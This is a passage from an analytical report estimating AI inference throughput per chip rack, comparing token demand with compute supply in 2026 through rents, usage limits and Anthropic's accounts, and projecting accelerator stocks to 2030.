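The parameters and the cache sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The processor has to fetch these numbers before it can calculate with them, and the rate at which it can do so is its memory bandwidth. Since a chip can fetch some data while it calculates with other data, the slower activity sets the pace:

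time = the longer of arithmetic time and data-movement time

In prefill, the chips fetch the parameters once and use them on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes longer than data movement. In decode, each fetch supports very little arithmetic, so data movement takes longer. Providers therefore process many users' requests in a batch, using one fetch of the parameters to produce a token for each request. But each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce the time spent reading caches.

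### One rack, step by step

In May 2026, Epoch AI used this reasoning to estimate how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce. Its example model is Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. At half a byte per parameter, the full model takes up 500 GB. The hardware is a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that together can do 720 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second, hold 13.4 TB in memory and read 576 TB per second.

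Suppose each of B users sends 8,000 input tokens and wants 1,000 output tokens. For each user, the parameter calculations in prefill require 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 = 5.1 × 10^14 operations, which take the rack 0.71 ms. Attention brings the total to about 1 ms per user. Reading the 500 GB of parameters takes 0.87 ms for the whole batch, and writing each user's 280 MB cache takes almost no time.

In decode, the rack reads the parameters 1,000 times, which takes 868 ms no matter how many users there are. Reading the caches adds about 0.5 ms per user.

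| Stage | Arithmetic (ms) | Data movement (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

With 100 users, prefill takes 100 ms of arithmetic and about 1 ms of data movement. Decode takes 50 ms of arithmetic and 918 ms of data movement, so the arithmetic units are idle about 95 percent of the time.

Kimi's design already reduces data movement by storing a compressed version of the keys and values. The compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention in decode but makes the cache much smaller. A model without it would spend longer reading its cache.

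Providers can use the idle arithmetic units with a technique called chunked prefill. While the rack is decoding one batch, it also works through the prompts of the next. The time for a full cycle is then the longer of total arithmetic and total data movement:

cycle time = the longer of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B ms

Data movement and arithmetic take equal time at about 870 users. In smaller batches, data movement is the limit, and adding users raises the rack's output because each read of the parameters serves more of them. In larger batches, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only makes everyone's answer slower. At 870 users, chunked prefill shortens the cycle from about 2.2 seconds to 1.3, which raises output by two thirds.

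Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the rack has to read the parameters. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a pass. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple decoding speed for a given batch but raise total output only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because they don't speed up prefill. The technique helps only while data movement is the bottleneck. In the simple formula, cutting data movement to a third lets the rack reach its maximum output with about 220 users instead of 870, but the maximum stays the same.

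That maximum is 1,000 tokens per 1.5 ms, or about 667,000 output tokens a second. Epoch AI gives figures of 610,000 and 640,000 in different places, both probably from its more detailed calculation, which allows for attention work that can't overlap with the rest. Epoch AI is also inconsistent about decode arithmetic, deriving 0.3 ms per user but using 0.5 ms in the cycle formula. With 0.3 ms, the critical batch would be about 1,090 users and the maximum 769,000 tokens a second. These differences are small compared with the gap between theoretical and actual throughput.

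### From theory to measured speeds

Real racks also lose time to communication between chips, imperfect software and uneven loads. To account for this, Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, a set of benchmarks by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips reach 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth, and each decoding step has an added delay of 5 ms.

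With a large enough batch, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so only the 65 percent factor applies. It reduces 610,000 tokens a second to 397,000, and 640,000 to 416,000. Epoch AI's final figure of 400,000 is consistent with either result.

More recent measurements are much lower. SemiAnalysis reports that a GB200 running Kimi models with the same prompt and answer lengths processes 8,980 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 64 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis prices these results per million total tokens, so the figure appears to include input. At eight input tokens per output token, that is about 1,000 output tokens a second per chip, or 72,000 per rack.

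Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI assumed that users would accept 35 tokens a second, and a rack can produce more in total if it serves each user more slowly. But even at 64 tokens a second per user, Epoch AI's fitted values give about 300,000 per rack without speculative decoding, four times the measured figure. Epoch AI acknowledges that the largest runs in its fit used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the 400,000 is an extrapolation.

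The assumption of 35 tokens a second is also rather low. In May 2026, ten of the eleven providers in a chart published by CoreWeave (2026) served Kimi K2.6 faster, at 38 to 205 tokens a second. Nvidia puts the most popular agent tools at about 60. For interactive use, 72,000 output tokens per rack is therefore the better estimate. The 400,000 figure is closer to what a provider might achieve on bulk work with excellent software.

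### The world's Blackwell chips

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 newer GB300 racks. Epoch AI multiplied its calibrated rates by these numbers and calculated that together the racks could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens. The total falls to 6 billion at 25,000 input tokens and 500 million at 128,000.

At the speeds SemiAnalysis measured, the same racks would produce about 3.7 billion tokens a second for the shortest requests. Epoch AI's totals also assume that every rack sold is running and serving Kimi, with none used for research or training. But they leave out all other chips, which made up about 60 percent of the world's computing capacity.

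Making the input 16 times as long reduces output 40-fold because of attention. During prefill, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so this work grows with the square of the input length. The table gives a rough breakdown of the arithmetic per request, using Epoch AI's formulas and assuming that attention takes 0.2 ms in the shortest prefill.

| Rack time per request (ms) | 8,000 input tokens | 25,000 | 128,000 |
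|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, parameters | 0.7 | 2.2 | 11 |
| Prefill, attention | 0.2 | 2.0 | 51 |
| Decode | 0.5 | 1.3 | 6 |
| Total | 1.4 | 5.5 | 69 |

Attention in prefill grows 256-fold and accounts for about three quarters of the prefill work at 128,000 tokens. Total prefill work grows 49-fold, close to the 40-fold drop in Epoch AI's totals.

For agents, though, the lowest total is too pessimistic. Epoch AI treats each request as new, but most of an agent's input is usually already in the KV cache. If 96 percent of the 128,000 tokens come from the cache, the rack computes only about 5,000, and the arithmetic per request falls from 69 ms to about 11 ms. Memory can then become the bottleneck. The arithmetic takes 17 ms at 65 percent of peak speed, while reading one user's cache 1,000 times takes about 8 ms at full bandwidth but 26 ms at the 30 percent that Epoch AI fitted. Even so, a rack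 could produce three to six times as many tokens as the total of 500 million implies, though the higher figure requires speculative decoding.

### From a token demand to a number of racks

The calculation also works in reverse:

racks = output tokens per second ÷ output tokens per second per rack

Published token totals usually include input, so a forecaster first has to convert them to output tokens. At eight input tokens per output token, 9 billion tokens a second include 1 billion output tokens. The next table shows how many racks would produce 1 billion output tokens a second under different conditions, with each chip counted as 2.53 H100e.

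| Conditions | Output tokens per second per rack | Racks | H100e (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 8,000 input tokens, Epoch AI's model | 400,000 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| Same, 25,000 input tokens | 125,000 | 8,000 | 1.5 |
| Same, 128,000 input tokens, no caching | 10,400 | 96,000 | 17 |
| Model with 450 billion active parameters, 8,000 input tokens | 48,000 | 21,000 | 3.8 |
| Kimi, 8,000 input tokens, measured at 64 tokens/s per user | 72,000 | 13,900 | 2.5 |
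| Same, measured at 103 tokens/s per user | 12,400 | 81,000 | 15 |
| Same, measured at 141 tokens/s per user | 5,900 | 171,000 | 31 |

The 450 billion active parameters are Nesov's guess for the Claude Opus 4 series. A model that size does 14 times as much parameter arithmetic per token as Kimi. It needs only about 8 times as many racks here because the calculation uses the same attention workload for both models, which probably underestimates the racks the larger model needs. Using 8-bit parameters instead of 4-bit ones would roughly double the time spent on parameter arithmetic and the amount of data to read.

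Speed makes the biggest difference in the measurements. Raising it from 64 to 141 tokens a second per user cuts a rack's output to about a twelfth and, according to SemiAnalysis, raises the cost per million tokens from $0.06 to $0.70. To serve people faster, a provider has to use smaller batches, so fewer users share each read of the parameters. A fixed delay in each decoding step also limits speed. With 100 users and Epoch AI's fitted values, a step takes about 8 ms, of which the delay is 5 ms, so each user gets 124 tokens a second, or about 370 if speculative decoding yields three tokens per step.

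More arithmetic capacity doesn't help at these speeds. A GB300 has 50 percent more 4-bit arithmetic capacity than a GB200 but the same memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* measured the GB300 at 10,203 total tokens a second per chip when each user received 63 tokens a second, 14 percent more than the GB200 at nearly the same speed per user. At about 140 tokens a second per user, the two chips have the same throughput.

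The measurements vary. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* gives only 5,601 total tokens a second per GB300 at 50 tokens a second per user, though serving each user more slowly should raise total output. SemiAnalysis reruns its tests as software changes, and this page covers only K2.6, while the comparison pools three Kimi models. Even forecasts based on measurements should allow for an error of at least a factor of two.

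All these rates apply to busy racks. If average demand is 60 percent of the daily peak and a provider wants to serve the peak without delays, it needs 1.67 times as many racks as average demand would require. It can reduce this excess by doing work that isn't urgent, such as generating rollouts, when few customers are online.

### What inference asks of a chip

Memory size limits how many conversations a rack can hold. Kimi's cache takes about 35 KB per token, or 4.5 GB for a conversation of 128,000 tokens. After loading the parameters, a GB200 rack has room for about 46,000 conversations of 8,000 tokens but only 2,900 of 128,000 tokens. Agents make this worse because the rack must either keep an agent's cache available while the agent waits for a tool to finish or repeat the prefill afterward.

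Bandwidth determines how quickly the rack can read those caches and the parameters. Dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by its bandwidth gives the number of operations it can do in the time it takes to read one byte. A lower number suits decode, and a higher one suits training and prefill. The specifications below for the GB200 and GB300 come from Epoch AI, and the others come from Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*.

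| Chip | 4-bit operations per second (10^15) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 10 | 186 | 8.0 | 1,250 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 15 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,880 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 | 288 | 22.0 | 1,590 |
| Google TPU 8t (training) | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 | 1,930 |
| Google TPU 8i (inference) | 10.1 | 288 | 8.6 | 1,170 |

Across the world's stock of chips, memory bandwidth has been growing 4.1× a year and arithmetic throughput 3.4×, according to Epoch AI. Rubin, one of the newest general-purpose chips, doesn't follow that pattern. It has 2.75× the bandwidth of a GB200 but 3.5× the arithmetic throughput.

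Low latency, meaning a short delay at each step, matters most for agents because the delays add up. The agent in the earlier example writes 25,000 tokens over 50 steps, which takes about seven minutes at 60 tokens a second but would take 11 seconds at 2,200.

### Separate chips for separate stages

No single chip is best at both prefill and decode, so the large chipmakers have started to specialize. Nvidia first planned CPX, a prefill accelerator for long inputs. In December 2025, it licensed technology from the start-up Groq on a non-exclusive basis, as CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) reports. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* explains that after this deal, Nvidia replaced the CPX plan with an accelerator for decode.

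Groq's design keeps data in SRAM, fast memory on the processor itself. According to Nvidia, each Groq 3 chip has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s, almost seven times the bandwidth of a Rubin chip's much larger memory. An LPX rack combines 256 of these chips, with 128 GB of SRAM and 40,000 TB/s in total. It has about 70 times the bandwidth of a GB200 rack but a hundredth of the memory. Kimi's parameters alone would nearly fill four such racks, leaving hardly any room for the cache.

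Nvidia therefore pairs LPX racks with Rubin racks. For a large model, the Rubin chips do the prefill, hold the KV cache and calculate attention, while the Groq chips do the rest of each layer, where speed depends mainly on how fast the parameters can be read. The Groq chips can also handle all of decode after prefill, or run a draft model whose proposed tokens the Rubin chips check.

Nvidia says this combination can produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200 racks when running a model with 2 trillion parameters. But the comparison assumes 400 tokens a second per user, a speed at which GB200 racks do very badly. Nvidia recommends ordinary Rubin racks for bulk work, where large batches keep the chips busy, so the gain across a mixed workload will be much smaller than 35-fold.

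Independent evidence for the speed comes only from a smaller model, Google's Gemma 4, whose 31 billion parameters fit easily in one rack's SRAM. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 output tokens a second on LPX with 100,000 tokens of input and 3,382 with 10,000. The result shows that a long context need not slow decoding, but not how many users the rack could serve at that speed. According to Nvidia, LPX was in full production by August 2026, when Nebius became the first AI cloud to adopt it.

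Google has divided its TPUs into separate lines for training and serving. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, presents the 8t for training and the 8i for serving, though either chip can do both jobs. The 8i has 384 MB of on-chip SRAM, three times as much as the previous generation, and Google sized it to hold the KV cache of reasoning models. But a single 8,000-token conversation with Kimi takes 280 MB of KV cache, so the 8i still depends on its 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory. Google also shortened the paths between chips to reduce delays. It says the 8i's performance per dollar is 80 percent better than the previous generation's.

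Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* has since added the 8i Max, which has twice the 8i's arithmetic throughput, SRAM and memory bandwidth. It still lists every eighth-generation TPU as coming soon, so these chips have probably added little to the capacity available to cloud customers in 2026.

Amazon's Trainium3 is a general-purpose chip with a relatively large amount of memory. A full system has 144 chips and does 362 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, according to Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025), almost exactly as many as a GB200 rack. *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists 20.7 TB of memory and 706 TB/s of bandwidth, 54 and 23 percent more than a GB200 rack. AWS also reports that Trainium3 produces more than five times as many output tokens per megawatt as Trainium2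 at similar speeds per user. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 outperformed the GB300 per dollar in tests by SemiAnalysis.

In December 2026, Amazon also turned to SRAM with Trainium3SR, a system that uses Trainium3 for prefill and a separate SRAM chip for decode. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the system raises the speed of Amazon's own Ergo model from 400 tokens a second to a peak of 2,200. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, which makes it a more demanding example than Gemma. The system is only in limited preview, and a peak speed for one user does not indicate its total output.

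For Trainium4, by contrast, due in the second half of 2027, Amazon targets ten times Trainium3's arithmetic but only five times its bandwidth and twice its memory, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). Using 4-bit parameters should partly make up for these smaller gains, since they take half as long to read as 8-bit ones, but they usually reduce accuracy. *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI* (Diamant, 2026) describes a coding method in the chip that achieves 98 percent of the precision theoretically possible with 4 bits.

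Specialized chips make H100e an even weaker guide to inference capacity. The unit measures only 8-bit arithmetic, so an LPX rack counts as about 159 H100e and a GB200 rack as 182. The LPX rack can't hold Kimi on its own, but as part of a larger system it could give users far faster answers. A forecaster who adds such racks to the stock should estimate the token output of the whole system instead of converting each rack separately.

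## Checking whether demand is outrunning supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4× a year, in line with the chips' arithmetic throughput. If both rates hold, demand will eventually exceed capacity, but the date depends heavily on the starting levels of demand and capacity.

### When demand would overtake capacity

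If S is the present supply of output tokens per second and D is the present demand, then:

years until they meet = ln(S/D) ÷ ln(10/3.4)

The divisor is about 1.08, so each factor of two between supply and demand takes about eight months to close. If supply grows 3.4× a year from Epoch AI's end-of-2025 estimates, by late May 2026 it reaches about 33 billion output tokens a second for short requests, 10 billion for medium ones and 800 million for long ones. Epoch AI gives only a range for demand, 200 million to 4 billion, whose geometric midpoint is about 900 million.

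| Input tokens per request | Demand of 200 million | Demand of 900 million | Demand of 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | early 2031 | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| 25,000 | early 2030 | mid-2028 | early 2027 |
| 128,000 | late 2027 | April 2026 | before 2026 |

The date is 3.4 years earlier with the longest requests than with the shortest, and 2.8 years earlier with the highest demand than with the lowest.

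The bottom row does not account for caching, which could raise a rack's output for agents three to six times and delay the crossing by 12 to 20 months. But using the speeds SemiAnalysis measured, instead of Epoch AI's fitted ones, makes the crossing about a year and a half earlier. A model as large as Nesov's guess for the Claude Opus 4 series needs about eight times as many racks as Kimi K2.6, which makes the crossing almost two years earlier.

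The growth rates matter even more. In the middle case, with 25,000 input tokens and demand of 900 million, demand overtakes supply after 2.2 years. If demand instead grows 4.6× a year, as traffic on Google's API recently did, this takes almost eight years. If inference capacity also grows 4.6× a year, which was Li's 2026 estimate, demand never catches up. Since the calculation can produce almost any date, prices and shortages are better evidence of whether demand is outrunning supply.

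### Chip rents in 2026

A chip normally rents for less each year as better ones arrive, so if the rent on old chips rises, that is a good sign that buyers want more computing capacity than they can get.

华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026) reports that most GPU rents reached a low in the first quarter of 2026, when the H100 and the newer B200 cost about 23 percent less than in January, and then rebounded sharply in April and May. By May, according to Epoch AI, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent that year, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity. If that rise is measured from the first-quarter low, it would only have returned rents to their January level.

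Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from a16z, found that by late October every chip tracked by the data company Ornn cost more to rent than in January, including the old A100. Rents were 9 to 143 percent higher than they would have been if the chips had lost value steadily over six years. 华商网 gives the 143 percent as the H200's price rise since January, which looks like a misreading.

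Rents for newer chips kept rising into December. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Ornn's price for a B200 rose from $6.38 an hour to $8.92 in three months, while SemiAnalysis recorded a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62. Ornn's latest price is about a third higher than SemiAnalysis's. Two measures of the H100's price were almost as far apart in mid-October, at $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing an advertised price from one month with a transaction price from another could therefore suggest a large rise or fall that never happened.

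### Usage limits and slow service

Most people who use AI don't rent chips, so they notice a shortage as usage limits and slower answers. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour limits within 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run out faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. According to Alderson, it also lowered Claude's default reasoning effort and temporarily removed older models from Claude Code. Claude's website was down for almost eight hours over 30 days, leaving it available 98.9 percent of the time.

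Lennart Heim, who formerly led compute research at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, told Scientific American that companies ration use because a subscriber who uses a model ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same fee. Raising prices would also balance demand with supply, but Heim thinks AI companies prefer usage limits because limits let everyone keep using the product.

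These events show a shortage at Anthropic more clearly than a worldwide one. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, and no company can add chips that fast. Heim said that OpenAI had more compute, and OpenAI's coding product offered more usage for the money. Also, chips may be idle at night even if usage limits tighten at peak hours.

But other companies had trouble too. Alibaba Cloud's chief executive said in November 2025 that the company could not install servers as fast as customer demand was growing. Four months later, Alderson found Alibaba's largest Qwen model producing only six tokens a second through OpenRouter. Google was still short of capacity in July 2026. Google's October limits on free Gemini users may have been a way to save money. But together, these cases and the rise in rents make a general shortage between April and October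 likely.

Alderson blames memory chips for much of it, and estimated in January that their supply would cap AI infrastructure at about 15 gigawatts until 2027. That estimate looks too low, because the 33 million H100e that chipmakers were on course to sell in 2026 would need about 27 gigawatts if all of them were GB200s.

### What Anthropic paid for extra capacity

A compute shortage can reduce an AI developer's profit margin, as Anthropic's accounts show. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic attributed the fall mainly to its $5.0 billion of short-term compute, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

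But only part of the $5.0 billion spent on this compute was a premium for renting at short notice. The four-point fall in margin on $17 billion of revenue is about $680 million. The premium could have been larger than that, because Anthropic also became more efficient in other ways. If it paid twice the long-contract price, the premium was $2.5 billion, or about 15 points of margin, and savings elsewhere offset most of it.

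Anthropic's unadjusted results make the shortage look worse than it is. The swing from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

SpaceX probably supplied much of the expensive capacity. It reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the two amounts match closely but doesn't conclude that they are the same. Anthropic expects to pay the high prices only temporarily, because it plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper capacity in data centers that partners will build for it.

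### Signs of spare capacity

Some evidence from late 2026 points towards a surplus. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), from the end of November, reports that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwells from $15.50 to about $11. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Brokers also think some start-ups rented more servers than they need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

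New American restrictions on remote access to advanced chips may explain part of this, because cloud companies had to drop Chinese customers. The head of one small cloud company told TechCrunch that about 1 gigawatt of capacity might return to the market, which he thought too little to cause a glut. His guess about the effect is reasonable, because 1 gigawatt supports only 2 to 4 percent of the chips now running, and that stock grows by as much in a week or two.

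Firms that publish rent indexes saw only a small, one-time dip. But their three-month comparisons can miss a fall in the most recent weeks, and both these firms and the brokers have a commercial interest in this market. SpaceX's new rent is still above Ornn's average for a B200, so the cut may only have brought an unusually high price closer to everyone else's. The evidence for a surplus is too recent and patchy to outweigh a rise in rents that lasted from April to December.

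### Demand at what price?

The main objection to Epoch AI's comparison is that demand isn't fixed. People use more tokens when the price falls and fewer when it rises, and they can switch to a smaller model.

Epoch AI's growth rate of 10× is based on tokens that companies served while prices were falling. Exponential View's average price per token fell by a factor of about 4.6 each year. At the lower end of its elasticity range, 1.2, the price cuts alone would multiply use by 6.3 each year. Growth at a constant price would then be only 1.6× a year, well below the growth in capacity. This calculation probably attributes some growth to price that better models caused, but it shows that 10× is too high for demand at a fixed price. Epoch AI acknowledges that price changes affected its figures.

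A shortage also raises prices, which reduces demand. Suppose supply and demand are equal today, and over the next year demand at today's price grows by a factor of 10 while capacity grows by a factor of 3.4. Buyers would then want 2.9 times as many tokens as the chips could produce. At a price elasticity of 1.2 to 1.8, the price would have to rise by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 to bring demand back in line with supply. Average token prices have not risen by anything like that much, so providers must have met demand in other ways.

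One way for supply to keep up with demand is to do the same work with less computing. Estimates by Epoch AI and Roodman suggest that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. Removing the effect of cheaper hardware leaves a factor of 3.4 to 8.7 from better models, better software and thinner profit margins. If margins played a small role, the world's capacity to do a fixed set of tasks is growing roughly 11× to 30× a year. That is at least as fast as Epoch AI thinks demand for tokens is growing, though rates based on benchmarks may overstate the growth in capacity.

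Users can also change suppliers. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a closed model of similar intelligence costs. A shortage of the largest models would therefore not necessarily leave ordinary users without AI. Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and to serve mainly work such as coding, while most people move to small ones. Sacra reports that Anthropic's prices already range from $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5 to $50 for Fable 5.1. But Anthropic was cutting prices on new model versions in the same quarter in which it paid a premium for chips, and a company with a severe shortage of its own models would not normally cut their prices.

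### Cheaper tokens create new uses

Efficiency gains save fewer chips, or none, if lower prices lead people to use more tokens. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the computing needed for each token falls by a factor k, the price falls equally, and the elasticity is ε, then total computing changes by a factor of:

k^(ε − 1)

A tenfold efficiency gain raises total computing by 58 percent if the elasticity is 1.2, and more than sixfold if it is 1.8. If the elasticity is below 1, the gain would reduce the number of chips needed. At 0.8, for example, total computing would fall by 37 percent.

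Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell in 2026 while chip rents rose. A strong rebound would produce this pattern, because cheaper tokens raise demand for the chips that make them. But providers may also have cut prices to win customers and accepted lower profits. A company that rents a B200 at $8.92 an hour and sells tokens at $2 per million has to sell about 1,240 tokens a second to pay the rent, up from about 890 three months earlier. If rents keep rising and token prices keep falling, providers whose software doesn't improve will start to lose money.

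Anthropic's results are weak evidence for a rebound. Its price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by only 3.4 percent, while use, valued at the old prices, grew 52 percent. Such small cuts can't explain so much growth, so most of it must have come from better products and new customers. Rising use can offset efficiency gains even when lower prices cause little of the rise.

中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that some trackers now show token use growing more slowly. OpenRouter's volume also levelled off in late summer, but Sternstein found it rising again by October.

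### Telling a shortage from overbuilding

High rents for AI chips today could mean that chipmakers will be unable to keep up with demand for years, or only that data centers are opening late. They could even lead to a surplus if buyers respond by ordering too many chips. Several measurements would help distinguish these cases.

| Evidence | Lasting shortage | Temporary shortage | Overbuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
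| Rent for immediate use | Stays high | Falls as new sites open | Falls and stays low |
| Rent agreed now for later years | Close to today's rent | Well below today's rent | Too low to recover the cost of the chips |
| Rent for old chips | Holds up for years | Returns to its usual decline | Falls towards the cost of electricity |
| Usage limits | Apply all day | Apply mostly at peak hours | Disappear |
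| Installed chips | Busy | Busy | Idle or sublet |

Prices agreed now for renting compute in later years may be the most useful evidence, because they reflect what buyers expect once today's construction delays have passed. Anthropic pays significantly less for compute under multi-year contracts than under short-term ones. This gap is most consistent with a temporary shortage, though large customers who commit for years usually get a discount even without one.

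Unsold servers could reflect a lack of buildings and power rather than weak demand. 中财网 reports a concern that chipmakers will deliver more chips than data centers can install. Servers could then pile up in warehouses while rents for working chips stay high. Falling rents don't necessarily mean weak demand either. At current rents, a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months, so if rents halved, it would still recover the cost in a year and a half.

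Overbuilding is a serious risk because developers sign contracts long before they know what customers will want. Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion by its November 10 filing, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It had only $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time. Anthropic has some protection because about $214 billion of an earlier $895 billion total is conditional or can be terminated. It also secures buildings early and delays ordering chips until it is surer of its needs.

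Anthropic's two SpaceX contracts will provide an early test of whether demand for chips still exceeds supply. At full delivery, they cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month. Either side can give 90 days' notice of termination from January 2027 on one contract and from March on the other, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic leaves and other customers quickly rent the same chips at a similar price, demand is still strong and Anthropic has just found something cheaper. If the chips stand idle or their rent falls sharply, the shortage of 2026 was probably temporary.

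## Projecting how many accelerators will be needed

Chipmakers are on course to sell about 33 million H100e in 2026. For 2028 or 2030, a forecaster has to estimate how many will exist, which depends on how much companies spend and how much computing each dollar buys, and compare that with how many the world will need, which depends on token demand and research budgets.

### What the money will buy

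The capacity added each year grows at this rate:

growth in capacity added = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

With spending up 70 percent a year and performance per dollar up 49 percent, the computing capacity added each year grows by a factor of 1.70 × 1.49, or about 2.5. For it to grow 4× a year, spending would have to grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7, each year.

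The table applies four rates of spending growth from the end of 2026, when the stock should be about 53 million H100e. Spending starts at $957 billion, the market research firm TrendForce's figure for nine large cloud companies in 2026, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The power column assumes that 2026's new chips match the GB200's efficiency and that each later year's chips do 30 percent more computation per watt.

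| Yearly growth in spending | Growth in capacity added | Stock, end of 2027 (million H100e) | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Spending in 2030 | IT power for 2030's new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49× | 103 | 177 | 452 | $1 trillion | 48 GW |
| 30% | 1.94× | 118 | 243 | 954 | $2.7 trillion | 136 GW |
| 70% | 2.5× | 137 | 345 | 2,170 | $8 trillion | 377 GW |
| 168% | 4× | 187 | 720 | 11,400 | $49 trillion | 2,470 GW |

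The last row is impossible without an economic transformation, since $49 trillion is nearly half of what the world now produces in a year. Even in the 70 percent row, the chips bought in a single year would draw most of the power the United States now uses on average. If spending stays flat, the stock still grows more than eightfold in four years, because each year's money buys better chips that add to the existing ones.

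Performance per dollar may not keep improving by 49 percent a year. Epoch AI found that it barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, it improved by about 30 percent a year. If it improved at that rate and spending grew by 30 percent a year, the stock would be about 640 million H100e in 2030 instead of 954 million.

### What users and researchers would need

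Suppose a developer has 1 million H100e and uses half of them for inference. If its inference capacity grows 5× a year and its development capacity 3×, it has 2.5 million and 1.5 million after one year, so inference takes 62.5 percent. After two years it has 12.5 million and 4.5 million, and inference takes 73.5 percent. In general, if inference starts with a share s and grows by a factor a each year while development grows by a factor b, its share after t years is:

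s × a^t ÷ (s × a^t + (1 − s) × b^t)

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Fleet after two years (million H100e) | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 73.5% |
| Inference grows 4× | 12.5 | 64% |
| Inference grows 7× | 29.0 | 84% |
| Development grows 2× | 14.5 | 86% |
| Development grows 4× | 20.5 | 61% |
| Inference starts at 27% | 13.3 | 51% |

The 27 percent comes from Anthropic's accounts. Kahn reports that the company spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026. If all of that went on compute, it was 27 percent of Anthropic's compute expense for those months. A starting inference share of one half may therefore be too high for Anthropic.

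The projected size of the fleet depends most on how fast inference grows, and increasingly so the longer the forecast runs. Lowering inference growth from 5× to 4× cuts the fleet after four years by 52 percent, while lowering development growth from 3× to 2× cuts it by 9 percent.

A forecaster can estimate the growth in inference chips by dividing the growth in tokens by the growth in tokens served per H100e. According to Li's 2026 figures, the world's inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6×, so each H100e could serve about 1.8 times as many tokens from a model of the same size. At that rate, inference chips would grow 5× a year if tokens grew about 9× a year.

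The same method gives a rough figure for the whole world. Suppose 40 million H100e are running at the end of 2026, with 24 million serving users and 16 million for development. The three token growth rates are Goldman Sachs's, the recent rate on Google's API, and the 10× that Epoch AI used in May.

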